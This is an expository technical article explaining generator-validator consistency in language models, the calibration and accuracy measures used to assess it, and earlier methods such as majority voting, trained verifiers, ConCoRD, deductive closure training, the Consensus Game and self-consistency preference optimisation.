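# Generator-Validator Consistency in Language Models: Does Agreeing with Its Own Checks Make a Model More Truthful and Better Calibrated?

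## Answering and checking: the background

A language model can answer a question, and it can also judge whether a proposed answer is right. Generator-validator consistency is the agreement between a model's answers and its judgments, which often conflict. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8" with 15 but replied "False" to the prompt "7+8=15, True or False". Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) opened *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* with this example and found that even GPT-4, then the leading model, was consistent only about three-quarters of the time. Newer models are still inconsistent. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) report in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* that a model may rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right option and then fail to pick that option.

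The *generator* is the model when a prompt asks it to produce an answer. The *validator*, which some papers call the verifier, evaluator or discriminator, is the same model when a prompt asks whether a particular answer is correct. A language model is a large set of numerical weights, fixed once training ends, that turns any text into probabilities for what comes next. Both roles use the same weights with different prompts. To use the model as a generator, an experimenter puts a question into a template, for example "What is 89541 - 9374?", and lets the model continue with an answer, such as 80167. To use it as a validator, the experimenter puts both the question and the answer into another template, which asks whether the computation is true or false.

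Both roles yield probabilities as well as words. In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define the generator's score for an answer as the probability of producing that exact string after the question. The validator's score is the probability of "Yes" after the checking prompt, and it measures how likely the model rates the answer to be correct. The generator-validator gap is the disagreement between the two roles. Some papers use the phrase for a difference in accuracy instead, as when a model answers 60% of questions correctly but judges 75% of proposed answers correctly. The disagreement can change without a matching change in the accuracy difference, and vice versa.

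### Consistency, truthfulness and calibration

Consistency is a relation between a model's own outputs, so measuring it doesn't require knowing the right answers. But a validator can agree with the generator every time just by labeling every answer "correct". To prevent this, Li and colleagues built their tests so that the consistent reply is sometimes "no".

Truthfulness is the degree to which a model's statements match the world. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests models with 817 questions meant to elicit popular misconceptions. It counts a claim as true only if it is literally true of the real world, whatever a tradition or belief system holds. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful. Lin and colleagues therefore also recorded whether answers were informative. The best model they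 tested, a version of GPT-3, gave truthful answers 58% of the time, but answers that were both true and informative only 21% of the time. Their human participant scored 94% and 87%.

Truthfulness also differs from honesty. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines an honest system as one that avoids asserting anything it does not believe, and a truthful system as one that mostly avoids stating falsehoods. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) attributes a false statement to dishonesty if the system assesses the statement as false, and to incompetence if the system assesses it as true. It adds that honesty has no operational meaning where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses as true.

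If we assume that the validator's verdict represents the model's own assessment, which is a large assumption, then a false answer that the model rejects on checking looks like dishonesty, and one that it confirms looks like plain error. Consistency training can act on the rejected answer because the model already produces evidence against it, but a confirmed answer leaves no disagreement between generator and validator for training to reduce.

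Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence. The confidence may be a number the model writes or a probability taken from its outputs.

A model can be consistent without being truthful or well calibrated. Suppose a model gives a country's largest city when asked for its capital. Asked for the capital of Australia, it answers Sydney with 90% confidence. Asked whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, it answers yes, again with 90% confidence. The model is consistent in both its answer and its confidence, but it is untruthful, since the capital is Canberra. This one mistake does not make it miscalibrated, because a calibrated model gets one in ten of its 90% answers wrong. But suppose it also gives and confirms the wrong city at 90% confidence for nine more countries, including Istanbul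 for Turkey, Toronto for Canada and São Paulo for Brazil. It is then badly miscalibrated, with none of its ten answers right, yet its consistency score is still perfect.

Other combinations are also possible. ChatGPT answered 7+8 correctly but was inconsistent about it. A model that gave those ten wrong capitals with confidence close to zero would be well calibrated but no more accurate.

### The measures

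Four invented answers are enough to compute the usual measures.

| Answer | Confidence | Correct? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes (1) | 0.01 |
| B | 0.9 | no (0) | 0.81 |
| C | 0.6 | yes (1) | 0.16 |
| D | 0.2 | no (0) | 0.04 |

*Accuracy* is the share of correct answers, here 50%. An accuracy score is only as reliable as the answer key. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that when a test requires an exact match, a valid answer counts as wrong if it is missing from the list of accepted forms.

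The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Here it is 1.02 divided by 4, or 0.255. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means its expected value is best when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being right. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, stating 90% gives 0.25, and stating 100% gives 0.30. Exaggerating confidence therefore makes the score worse on average, even though it improves the score whenever the answer turns out to be right.

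*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) sort answers into ten bins by confidence and weight each bin's gap by its share of the answers. A and B share a bin with 90% average confidence and 50% accuracy, so its gap is 0.4 and its weight is 0.5. C and D are in separate bins, with gaps of 0.4 and 0.2 and a weight of 0.25 each. The ECE is (0.5 × 0.4) + (0.25 × 0.4) + (0.25 × 0.2) = 0.35.

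*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Of the two correct answers, A ties with B and beats D, while C loses to B and beats D. The AUROC is therefore 2.5 out of 4, or 0.625. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.

A change in confidences can improve ECE while leaving AUROC unchanged or making it worse. Halving every confidence in the table preserves the ranking, so AUROC stays at 0.625, but ECE falls from 0.35 to 0.225. Giving all four answers a confidence of 0.5 reduces ECE to zero, because half of them are right, but AUROC falls to 0.5 because the confidences no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A claim that a method improves "confidence" therefore means little unless we know which measure changed.

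Damani and colleagues report a real case of overconfidence. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require facts from more than one paragraph, and rewarded it only for correct answers. The trained model reached 63% accuracy, with a Brier score of 0.37, an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy would get the same three scores if it declared 100% confidence in every answer.

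One more measure matters when a model may decline to answer. The *error rate* is the share of all questions that it answers wrongly, and it no longer follows from accuracy, because some questions end in an abstention. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
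| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini answers slightly more questions correctly than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but its error rate is almost three times as high. Of the questions each model chose to answer, o4-mini got about 24% right and gpt-5-thinking-mini about 46%. Benchmarks that give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know" reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the confident falsehood that remains after training to this kind of scoring.

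### Truth without an answer key

All of these measures require known correct answers. The main attraction of consistency is that it can be measured without them. A developer can ask a model a million questions without knowing any of the answers, have the model check each of its replies, and train it on the results of those checks.

There is reason to expect that a model's own checks can improve its answers somewhat. Kalai and colleagues argue that producing a valid answer is in a sense harder than judging one, because producing it implicitly involves judging every candidate. If a model's checks are better than its answers, the checks contain information that is missing from its answers. Suppose a generator gets 60 of 100 questions right, and the validator accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. It accepts 48 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so 80% of the accepted answers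 are correct, compared with 60% of all the answers, without any labelling by people. Training on the accepted answers would make the generator more accurate.

Filtering by agreement helps only to the extent that the checks reject false answers more often than true ones. If the validator accepts 80% of the wrong answers as well as 80% of the right ones, the accepted set is 60% correct, the same as before filtering. On questions where the generator and validator share a misconception, the checks will not reject false answers more often, and the developer has no labels to detect this.

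Consistency training would be most valuable where no one can supply the correct answers. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, study techniques for steering models towards truthful outputs on tasks beyond human ability, some of which use no outside labels. One application they consider is detecting AI systems that break the law in ways humans would not notice. They warn that in such applications, an inadequate method could go unnoticed until it fails catastrophically. They tested existing and new techniques on datasets with realistic complications, and none performed reliably on all of them. The tests covered prompts and simple classifiers on a model's internal activations, but not fine-tuning the model itself, so the results are a reason for caution about consistency training but don't show whether it works.

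### An early proposal

The idea of training a model on its own truth judgements is older than the term generator-validator consistency. *Naive self-supervised approaches to truthful AI* (ryan_greenblatt, 2021), a short post on the forum LessWrong dated 23 October 2021, describes one way to do this. A model such as GPT-3 answers questions, and a "judge" copy of the same model assesses whether the answers are truthful. The answering model is then trained, probably by reinforcement learning, so that the judge labels its answers truthful more often.

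The LessWrong proposal adapted its judge from a tool in TruthfulQA. Lin and colleagues had fine-tuned a smaller GPT-3 model, GPT-judge, to classify answers as true or false, using about 22,000 human-labeled examples. It agreed with human verdicts 90 to 96% of the time on answers from models it had not seen. The LessWrong proposal used the judge for training instead of evaluation and dropped the fine-tuning and the labels, so it needed only a supply of questions.

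ryan_greenblatt did not expect much. The post calls the approach "extremely naive" and presumes that it would improve truthfulness only a little. One worry was that the model would adapt the style of its answers so as to look truthful to itself, with an unknown amount of real improvement underneath. Another was that any gain might stay confined to the questions used in training; the post asks how training on TruthfulQA's own questions would compare with training on unrelated ones. Among the possible extensions was to let the judge read relevant passages from a source such as Wikipedia, which would bring in evidence from outside the model.

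A commenter replied that reinforcement learning was unnecessary because one could fine-tune the model on the answers the judge accepts. Li and colleagues tested a method close to this two years later. Another commenter had heard of similar experiments that helped, many of them unpublished, but could not cite any. The thread is weak evidence, but the two concerns raised in it are worth checking in any later result: whether the judge rewards answers that are true or ones that only look true, and whether the improvement extends to questions outside the training set.

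### Scoring related answers together

The LessWrong scheme links one answer to one check. In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) want comparisons like this to become a general part of training because, they argue, the usual objectives score each answer alone. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of a particular reply to a particular prompt. Reinforcement learning raises the expected reward of a reply, again one prompt at a time. Neither objective includes a term for how two replies relate.

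Some faults are invisible on those terms. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is the paper's leading case. A model may give one answer to a user who hints at one belief and a different answer to a user who hints at the opposite, and each reply may read perfectly well by itself. Only a comparison of the two reveals that the user's opinion drove the answer. Pres and colleagues therefore define a consistency function φ over a group of inputs x₁, …, xₙ and the model's outputs y₁, …, yₙ:

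φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ) = **1**[R(x₁, …, xₙ) → S(y₁, …, yₙ)] − 1

R is a relation among the inputs, and S is the relation that should hold among the outputs whenever R holds. The bold **1** equals 1 if the implication in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. So φ is 0 for a consistent group and −1 for an inconsistent one, and it is also 0 when R does not hold among the inputs. For sycophancy, R holds when two prompts contain the same question but reveal different preferences, and S holds when the two answers mean the same. One way to train on φ is to add its average value to the ordinary training objective, multiplied by a weight that sets how much consistency matters relative to the rest of the objective.

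The opening example fits the template if R holds when one prompt asks for 7+8 and the other asks whether the model's answer is correct, and S holds when the check confirms the answer. ChatGPT's "15" followed by "False" scores −1. But "16" followed by "True" would score 0, the best possible score, because no term in φ depends on the correct sum.

Pres and colleagues use "self-consistency" for a whole family of properties that includes generator-validator consistency, although others had already given that name to majority voting over sampled answers. They place generator-validator consistency under *self-alignment*, in which a model's evaluations of its behaviour are used to change that behaviour. They contrast this with *self-description*, in which training changes the model's reports about itself to fit its behaviour. The difference matters a good deal for truthfulness. When a sound check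 rejects a false answer, training can raise φ from −1 to 0 either by correcting the answer or by teaching the validator to accept the falsehood.

Part of the paper's case for the framework is practical. It argues that judging whether two replies agree is easier than writing consistent replies from scratch, so existing models can do much of the judging, often without an outside source of truth. Calibration is an exception, since its version of φ requires knowing which answers were right. To rule out trivial solutions, the paper proposes optimising φ together with an ordinary objective based on ground-truth data or rewards, rather than training on agreement alone.

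## Earlier methods: voting, logical checks and separate verifiers

Researchers used agreement to find better answers before anyone measured generator-validator consistency. Some compared a model's sampled answers with one another, some used a second model to score answers, and others checked a statement against its logical consequences. The Consensus Game later compared the generator with the validator directly. Several of these methods change only which answer a system returns, while others retrain the model.

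### Majority voting

Majority voting compares a model's answers to the same question. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method, which has three steps:

1. Prompt the model with a few worked examples, so that it writes out its reasoning before its answer.
2. Sample many replies, choosing each next word partly at random.
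3. Ignore the reasoning and return the most frequent final answer.

In one example, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The question is how far he rode between the stops. When Google's PaLM-540B always chose the most likely next word, it computed 60 − 20 and answered 40. Two sampled replies reached the correct answer, 25, in different ways. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Suppose ten samples give 25 four times, 40 twice and four other answers once each. Then 25 wins the vote, even though six of the ten samples are wrong.

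*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that voting can recover the correct answer even from a model that is right only 30% of the time, provided its wrong answers are diverse. In 40 samples, such a model would give about 12 correct answers. If the rest were split evenly among seven wrong answers, each would get about four votes. But if half of all samples give the same wrong answer, that answer gets about 20 votes and wins, and drawing more samples makes it more likely to win. A widespread misconception is likely to cause this kind of repeated error.

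Wang and colleagues drew 40 samples per question. Voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 28.9% to 33.8% on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several documents. The method needs no training and no labels beyond the worked examples in the prompt, but it works only if a program can match the final answers.

On GSM8K, the share of samples that agreed with the winning answer correlated strongly with accuracy, so Wang and colleagues suggest using it as a measure of confidence. The probabilities that the model assigned to whole replies were much less useful. Weighting each vote by its reply's probability, adjusted for length, gave 74.1% accuracy, compared with 74.4% for an unweighted vote, because the model gave right and wrong solutions similar probabilities. Samples can also agree on a correct answer even when the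 reasoning in some of them is wrong. Two samples correctly denied that Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States, but one relied on inaccurate population figures.

Those gains are smaller in newer models. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 models. On HotpotQA, 20 samples improved Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by only 0.4 percentage points, or one question out of 250, at about 20 times the cost. On the mathematics test MATH-500, the same model did best with about ten samples and slightly worse beyond 15. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 98% to 99.6% with 15 samples, which removed four-fifths of its few errors.

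The old and new HotpotQA figures are not strictly comparable, because Loo had a second model pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes. Loo's explanation is that a strong model's samples are nearly identical, which leaves little for a vote to correct. Voting also cannot correct an error that every sample shares. Loo acknowledges that both tests may be too easy to show where the method still helps. However, *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that majority voting hurts small models on most hard science problems.

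This depends partly on the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. According to *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), low temperatures risk amplifying a model's biases, while high temperatures require very large samples before the vote settles.

### Trained verifiers

A vote fails when some wrong answer turns up more often than the correct one. A good judge can still pick the correct answer, as long as at least one sample contains it. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, compared each candidate solution with the score of a second model, trained to recognise correct solutions. They created GSM8K for this work and proceeded as follows:

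1. Fine-tune a GPT-3 model, the generator, on the roughly 7,500 training problems and their solutions.
2. Sample 100 new solutions to each training problem, and label a solution correct if its final answer is correct.
3. Train a separate model, the verifier, to predict those labels.
4. For each test problem, sample 100 solutions and return the one with the highest verifier score.

This method needs the correct final answer to every training problem as a label. Nobody has to grade the reasoning, so a solution that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning counts as correct. Unlike the validator in generator-validator consistency, the verifier has its own weights and was trained using known answers. Its agreement with the generator is therefore a different kind of evidence from a model's agreement with itself.

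With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without a verifier. For comparison, Wang and colleagues list scores at 175 billion parameters of 35% with fine-tuning alone and 55% with a verifier. Smaller generators benefit too. In *TinyGSM* (2023), a 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 68.2% on GSM8K after fine-tuning on synthetic problems and 81.5% with a verifier trained on the original labelled problems. But Cobbe and colleagues found that verification did not help when they had few training problems. They suspect that the verifier then overfits to the correct answers before it learns to recognize correct reasoning.

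In Cobbe and colleagues' experiments, accuracy with the 6-billion-parameter verifier rose as the number of candidate solutions grew to 400, and then declined. They attribute the decline to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, which become easier to find as the search widens. The 2021 LessWrong post raised the same worry about answers that merely look truthful to a judge, and here the problem arose even though the verifier was trained on correct labels. A large generator with a small verifier also did much better than the reverse, which suggests to Cobbe and colleagues that verifiers often rely on fairly coarse cues instead of checking solutions thoroughly. Combining the verifier with voting helped, and with 100 candidates the best results came from a majority vote among the verifier's top three to five.

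### Logical consistency across statements

Voting and verification treat each question separately. Answers to different questions can also conflict, and the conflict may reveal which answer is wrong. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Macaw, a question-answering model that answers yes when asked whether a sparrow is a bird and whether birds have feet, but no when asked whether a sparrow has feet.

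ConCoRD compares answers to related questions. The language model first proposes candidate answers with probabilities. A separate natural language inference model, trained to detect when one sentence implies or contradicts another, then estimates the relations between candidates. Finally, a solver searches for the combination of answers with the highest score. The score is the product of the odds, p/(1−p), of each chosen answer and, for each violated relation, 1 minus the inference model's confidence in that relation.

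Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a model that answers "Tbilisi" when asked for the capital of Afghanistan and again when asked for the capital of Georgia. Suppose it gives Tbilisi 60% and Kabul 40% for Afghanistan, and Tbilisi 90% and Batumi 10% for Georgia. Suppose also that the inference model is 90% sure that Tbilisi cannot be the capital of both. With these invented numbers, and equal weight on the two models, the products are:

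| Afghanistan | Georgia | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Tbilisi | Tbilisi | 1.5 × 9 × 0.1 = 1.35 |
| Kabul | Tbilisi | 0.67 × 9 = 6 |
| Tbilisi | Batumi | 1.5 × 0.11 = 0.17 |
| Kabul | Batumi | 0.67 × 0.11 = 0.07 |

ConCoRD therefore changes the first answer to Kabul, which is correct. But if the model were 90% sure of Tbilisi for Afghanistan and only 60% sure of it for Georgia, the same calculation would keep the false answer and change the true one to Batumi. The two answers would then be consistent, but both would be wrong. Resolving contradictions this way improves accuracy only if the more confident answer is usually the right one.

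On BeliefBank, a set of 12,636 simple facts about 85 entities, more consistent answers were mostly more accurate too. For the smaller of two Macaw models, ConCoRD raised consistency from 0.835 to 0.920 and F1, an accuracy measure suited to a test where most correct answers are "no", from 0.831 to 0.914. But when Mitchell and colleagues replaced the estimated relations with the hand-collected rules they used to measure consistency, consistency rose further, to 0.934, while F1 fell to 0.862.

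ConCoRD leaves the question-answering model's parameters unchanged, but it needs a labelled validation set to tune how much weight the inference model gets relative to the original model and how confident an estimated relation must be before it counts.

*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) applies the logical check during training. The method starts from seed statements, which may come from a trusted source or from the model itself. The model writes further statements that each seed implies or contradicts, then estimates the probability that each statement is true. The procedure selects the most probable set of true-or-false labels consistent with these implications and contradictions, and fine-tunes the model on the result.

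Suppose the seed is "Country music originated in the United Kingdom", and the model gives it a 60% chance of being true. It gives 20% to an implication, "The UK is famous for country music", and 90% to a contradicting statement, "Country music originated in the United States". If the seed is true, the implication must be true and the contradicting statement false, for a joint probability of 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012. If the seed is false, the other two statements can each be true or false, and the best combination has probability 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288. The procedure therefore labels the seed false, although the model rated it more likely true than false. However, the constraints restrict the other labels only when the seed is labeled true, so a single implication wrongly given a low probability can cause a true seed to be labeled false.

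Akyürek and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the method, with one implication per seed and no consistency check, raises the probability of answering a question correctly under two conditions. The model's answer to the related seed question must be correct with probability at least p\*, and seeing a correct seed answer must multiply its chance of answering the new question correctly by at least 1/p\* on average. For example, if p\* is 0.8 and the model is right half the time unaided, a correct seed must raise its accuracy to at least 62.5%. Cases with a correct seed then contribute at least 0.8 × 0.625 = 50% accuracy overall, which matches the original, so any correct answers that follow a wrong seed are a net gain. The guarantee is harder to meet when the model is often wrong about related questions. If seeds are right only half the time, the same model would have to answer correctly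 every time it saw a correct one.

They tested the method on CREAK, a set of true and false claims about well-known entities, with Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta. Ordinary prompting classified 71.7% of the claims correctly, and training on statements the model had generated itself raised accuracy to 83.5%. The method needed no labelled training set, though the prompts that estimated truth included a few labelled examples. Accuracy was 77.5% without the consistency check, so the logic contributed. But training only on the model's judgments of the seed statements, with no implications or contradictions, already gave 80.0%, with wide variation between runs. Much of the gain may therefore come from training the model on its own judgments rather than from deduction.

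A further test used 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as that Zendaya was raised in the US and that she was raised in Scotland. Training reduced the share of pairs in which the model called both claims true from 34.4% to 19.2%, and raised accuracy from 63.2% to 73.0%. As with ConCoRD's hand-collected rules, the most coherent version was not the most accurate. A version that generated only contradictions cut the incoherent pairs further, to 12.0%, but was slightly less accurate, at 72.0%.

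When the seed statements come from a trusted source, the same procedure teaches a model what new facts imply. After fine-tuning on sentences that name a celebrity's parent, Llama-2-7B could name the child of a given parent only 2.2% of the time, compared with 48.3% with deductive closure training. The procedure would teach the implications of a false seed statement just as readily, and Akyürek and colleagues warn that it could train models towards logically consistent falsehoods.

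### The Consensus Game

None of the methods described so far directly reconciles a model's answers with its own verdicts on them. Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *The Consensus Game*, treat the generator and the validator, which they call the discriminator, as partners in a game. A coin flip selects "correct" or "incorrect", and only the generator sees the result. The generator then picks one answer from a fixed list of candidates. The validator sees that answer and guesses the result of the flip. Both players score 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise.

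Let G(y|v) be the probability that the generator picks answer y when the coin says v, and D(v|y) the probability that the validator guesses v on seeing y. The expected payoff to each player is

u = ½ Σ G(y|v) · D(v|y),

summed over both values of v and all candidate answers. The players score well when they agree on which answers count as correct.

This payoff doesn't depend on which answers are true. Asked where Barack Obama was born, the generator could use "Nairobi" to signal "correct" and "Honolulu" to signal "incorrect", and the validator could interpret them the same way. Both would receive the maximum payoff, and neither could do better by changing strategy alone, so agreeing on the false answer is a Nash equilibrium. Jacob and colleagues therefore subtract from each player's payoff a penalty equal to λ times the distance between its current strategy and its initial one. The initial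 strategies come from the language model's own probabilities, so the players settle on an agreement close to those probabilities.

To find that agreement, the two players adjust their strategies in turn-by-turn simulation. After round t, the generator has an average value for each answer,

Qₜ(y|v) = (1/2t) · [D₁(v|y) + … + Dₜ(v|y)],

which is half the average probability that the validator interpreted y as v. Its next strategy is

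Gₜ₊₁(y|v) ∝ exp{ [Qₜ(y|v) + λ log G₁(y|v)] / [1/(ηt) + λ] },

where η is a learning rate and ∝ means that the values are rescaled to sum to 1. The validator's rule is the same with the roles exchanged. As t grows, 1/(ηt) vanishes and the rule approaches G₁(y|v) · exp(Q(y|v)/λ), the initial probability multiplied by a bonus for agreement. Jacob and colleagues set λ and η to 0.1 and ran 5,000 rounds. Since Q lies between 0 and 0.5, the bonus can favour one answer over another by a factor of at most e⁵, or about 148. If the generator starts out rating a falsehood more than 148 times as likely as the truth, the validator can never reverse the order.

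The procedure needs no labels and doesn't change the model's weights, and each round takes about 40 microseconds. Jacob and colleagues tested it on LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The initial generator strategy already compares an answer's probability after "Answer:" with its probability after "Incorrect Answer:", which reduces the advantage of strings that are likely after either prompt. The table separates the effect of this comparison from the effect of the game. Its figures are percentages, and the first column shows ordinary generation.

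| Test and model | Generator | Generator with contrast | Validator | Generator after the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, 7B | 47.3 | 56.5 | 42.7 | 58.7 |
| ARC-Challenge, 13B | 51.9 | 59.3 | 48.5 | 61.1 |
| MMLU, 7B | 30.4 | 30.5 | 40.4 | 39.4 |
| MMLU, 13B | 41.7 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 44.9 |
| HHH, 13B | 60.2 | 57.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| TruthfulQA, 7B | 33.4 | 34.9 | 34.2 | 34.6 |
| TruthfulQA, 13B | 33.1 | 34.6 | 39.1 | 39.8 |

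On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 11.4 points over ordinary generation and beat the published scores of much larger models. But 9.2 of those points came from the contrast between prompts and 2.2 from the game. On MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, the game added three points at 13 billion parameters but did slightly worse than the validator alone at 7 billion. On HHH, a test of helpful, honest and harmless replies, the 13-billion-parameter validator scored eight points lower when the game combined its judgments with those of a weaker generator. Different values of λ raised the score to 70.6%, but a developer would need labels to know which values to choose.

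The TruthfulQA results are the most direct evidence about truthfulness. Each method ranked ten sampled answers, and an answer counted as right if its wording overlapped more with the reference truths than with the reference falsehoods. The larger model improved by almost seven points over ordinary generation, but the validator alone accounted for six of them, and the remaining 0.8 is well within the variation between runs. The smaller model barely improved under any method. So the larger model's checks contained useful information about truth, but these results give little reason to think that agreement between generator and validator improved truthfulness further.

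### Training on self-agreement

Voting and the Consensus Game must be run again for every new question. If agreement identifies better answers, a developer can instead train the model to give those answers on the first attempt. Both methods below do this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies and makes the preferred reply more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was before training.

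In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues applied the idea to short biographies and answers to medical questions. They sampled several replies to each prompt and used GPT-3.5 to split each reply into single claims. In one version, a fact-checking model compared the claims with Wikipedia. The other version used no reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and a Llama model answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of those answers that matched the most common one. In each pair of replies, the one with the higher average score became the preferred reply.

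This score measures how consistent the model's sampled answers are, which is not quite the same as whether they support the claim. Suppose a biography gives Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace as London, but 18 of the 20 sampled answers are Paris. The largest group has a 90% share, so the false claim gets a high score even though most of the samples contradict it.

Neither version needs human labels, though both need GPT-3.5. Tian and colleagues took all confidence samples from Llama-1-7B, even when they were training Llama-2. Only the Llama-1 results therefore show a model learning from its own confidence:

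| Llama-1-7B | Biographies: right / wrong claims | Share right | Medical: right / wrong claims | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 13.8 / 12.2 | 56.8% | 10.8 / 6.3 | 63.0% |
| Trained on own confidence | 10.6 / 2.9 | 78.3% | 12.3 / 6.9 | 64.2% |
| Trained on Wikipedia checks | 14.8 / 3.8 | 81.2% | 10.9 / 4.5 | 70.7% |

In biographies, training on confidence removed three-quarters of the wrong claims but also almost a quarter of the right ones. In medical answers it had little effect, and the number of wrong claims rose slightly. The Wikipedia version reduced errors in both tasks without losing correct claims. The paper's headline result also comes from the Wikipedia version, which had error rates 58% lower in biographies and 40% lower in medical answers than Meta's chat version of Llama-2. For the confidence version, the reductions were about 39% and 19%.

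The people and medical conditions in the tests did not appear in training, so the gains extend to new subjects, though within the same two tasks. The tests also used Wikipedia-based scoring, which could have favoured the version trained on it. But human raters confirmed that version's improvement, judging 84.6% of its biographical claims correct, up from 58.2%. Tian and colleagues report no such human check for the confidence version.

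Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, used majority voting to build the pairs. For each mathematics problem, their model sampled eight solutions. A solution with the most common final answer became the preferred one, and a solution with the least common answer became the rejected one. They discarded problems on which no answer won at least half the votes, and gave each remaining pair a weight:

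w = (votes for the preferred answer − votes for the rejected answer) / number of samples.

If the votes on the bike-trip problem were five for 25, two for 40 and one for 35, the method would prefer a solution ending in 25, reject the one ending in 35, and weight the pair at (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. The weight multiplies the whole training loss, which for a preferred solution y⁺ and a rejected solution y⁻ is

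−w · log σ(β log[M(y⁺)/M₀(y⁺)] − β log[M(y⁻)/M₀(y⁻)]) − (αw/|y⁺|) · log M(y⁺).

M is the model in training, M₀ is the same model at the start of the round, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and α and β are constants. The first term is DPO. The second directly raises the probability of the preferred solution, adjusted for its length |y⁺|. After one round, the improved model votes again on the old problems and on new model-written ones before a second round of training.

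Two rounds of training raised Llama-3 8B's single-answer accuracy on GSM8K from 41.2% to 63.9%. The same kind of training with correct answers reached 64.3%, so the votes were almost as useful as labels. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, accuracy rose from 14.5% to 19.7%, compared with 20.3% for training with labels. The vote-based method still used some labels, because Prasad and colleagues chose the voting threshold and the best version of the model using a labelled development set.

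The votes worked well because vote share correlated with accuracy on these problems, at about 0.8. Prasad and colleagues also tried different vote thresholds on MATH. When a winning answer needed only 10% of the votes, preferred solutions were right 18 percentage points more often than rejected ones. At 70%, the difference was 68 points, but fewer than 700 pairs remained, and the trained model was barely better than the original. A 50% threshold gave the best results. So where a model is usually wrong, the method has either poor pairs or few pairs to train on.

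They also trained on ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, and raised the share the model solved from 11.6% to 18.1%, ahead of Llama-3 70B at 17.2%. Only the test puzzles were public, so they trained on those puzzles without the solutions. The result shows that a model can improve on problems it has practised without an answer key, but it is weak evidence that the model would improve on unseen puzzles.

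Training made the models' sampled answers agree more often on every test, but only partly because the models became more accurate. Prasad and colleagues suspect that preference training also makes outputs less diverse, and that the model learns to give its earlier majority answer in a single attempt. On GSM8K, voting with eight samples scored 71.5% after the first round of training and 71.1% after the second, even though single answers improved. A higher vote share after such training therefore does not necessarily mean that the model is more likely to be right.

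Prasad and colleagues chose to use votes rather than have the model judge its own answers, citing evidence that language models struggle to judge their own solutions to complex problems. Consistency fine-tuning relies on those judgments, because it trains a model only on answers that its validator confirms.

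## Why a model's answers and its checks come apart

Consistency training uses a model's checks as evidence about its answers, so it matters why the two differ and which is more often right. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of gap between answering and checking.

A *factual* gap is the gap between recalling a fact and recognising it. A model may fail to name the capital of France but accept Paris when a prompt suggests it. Answering requires the model to produce a whole name, choosing each piece from its full vocabulary, while checking only requires it to choose between "true" and "false".

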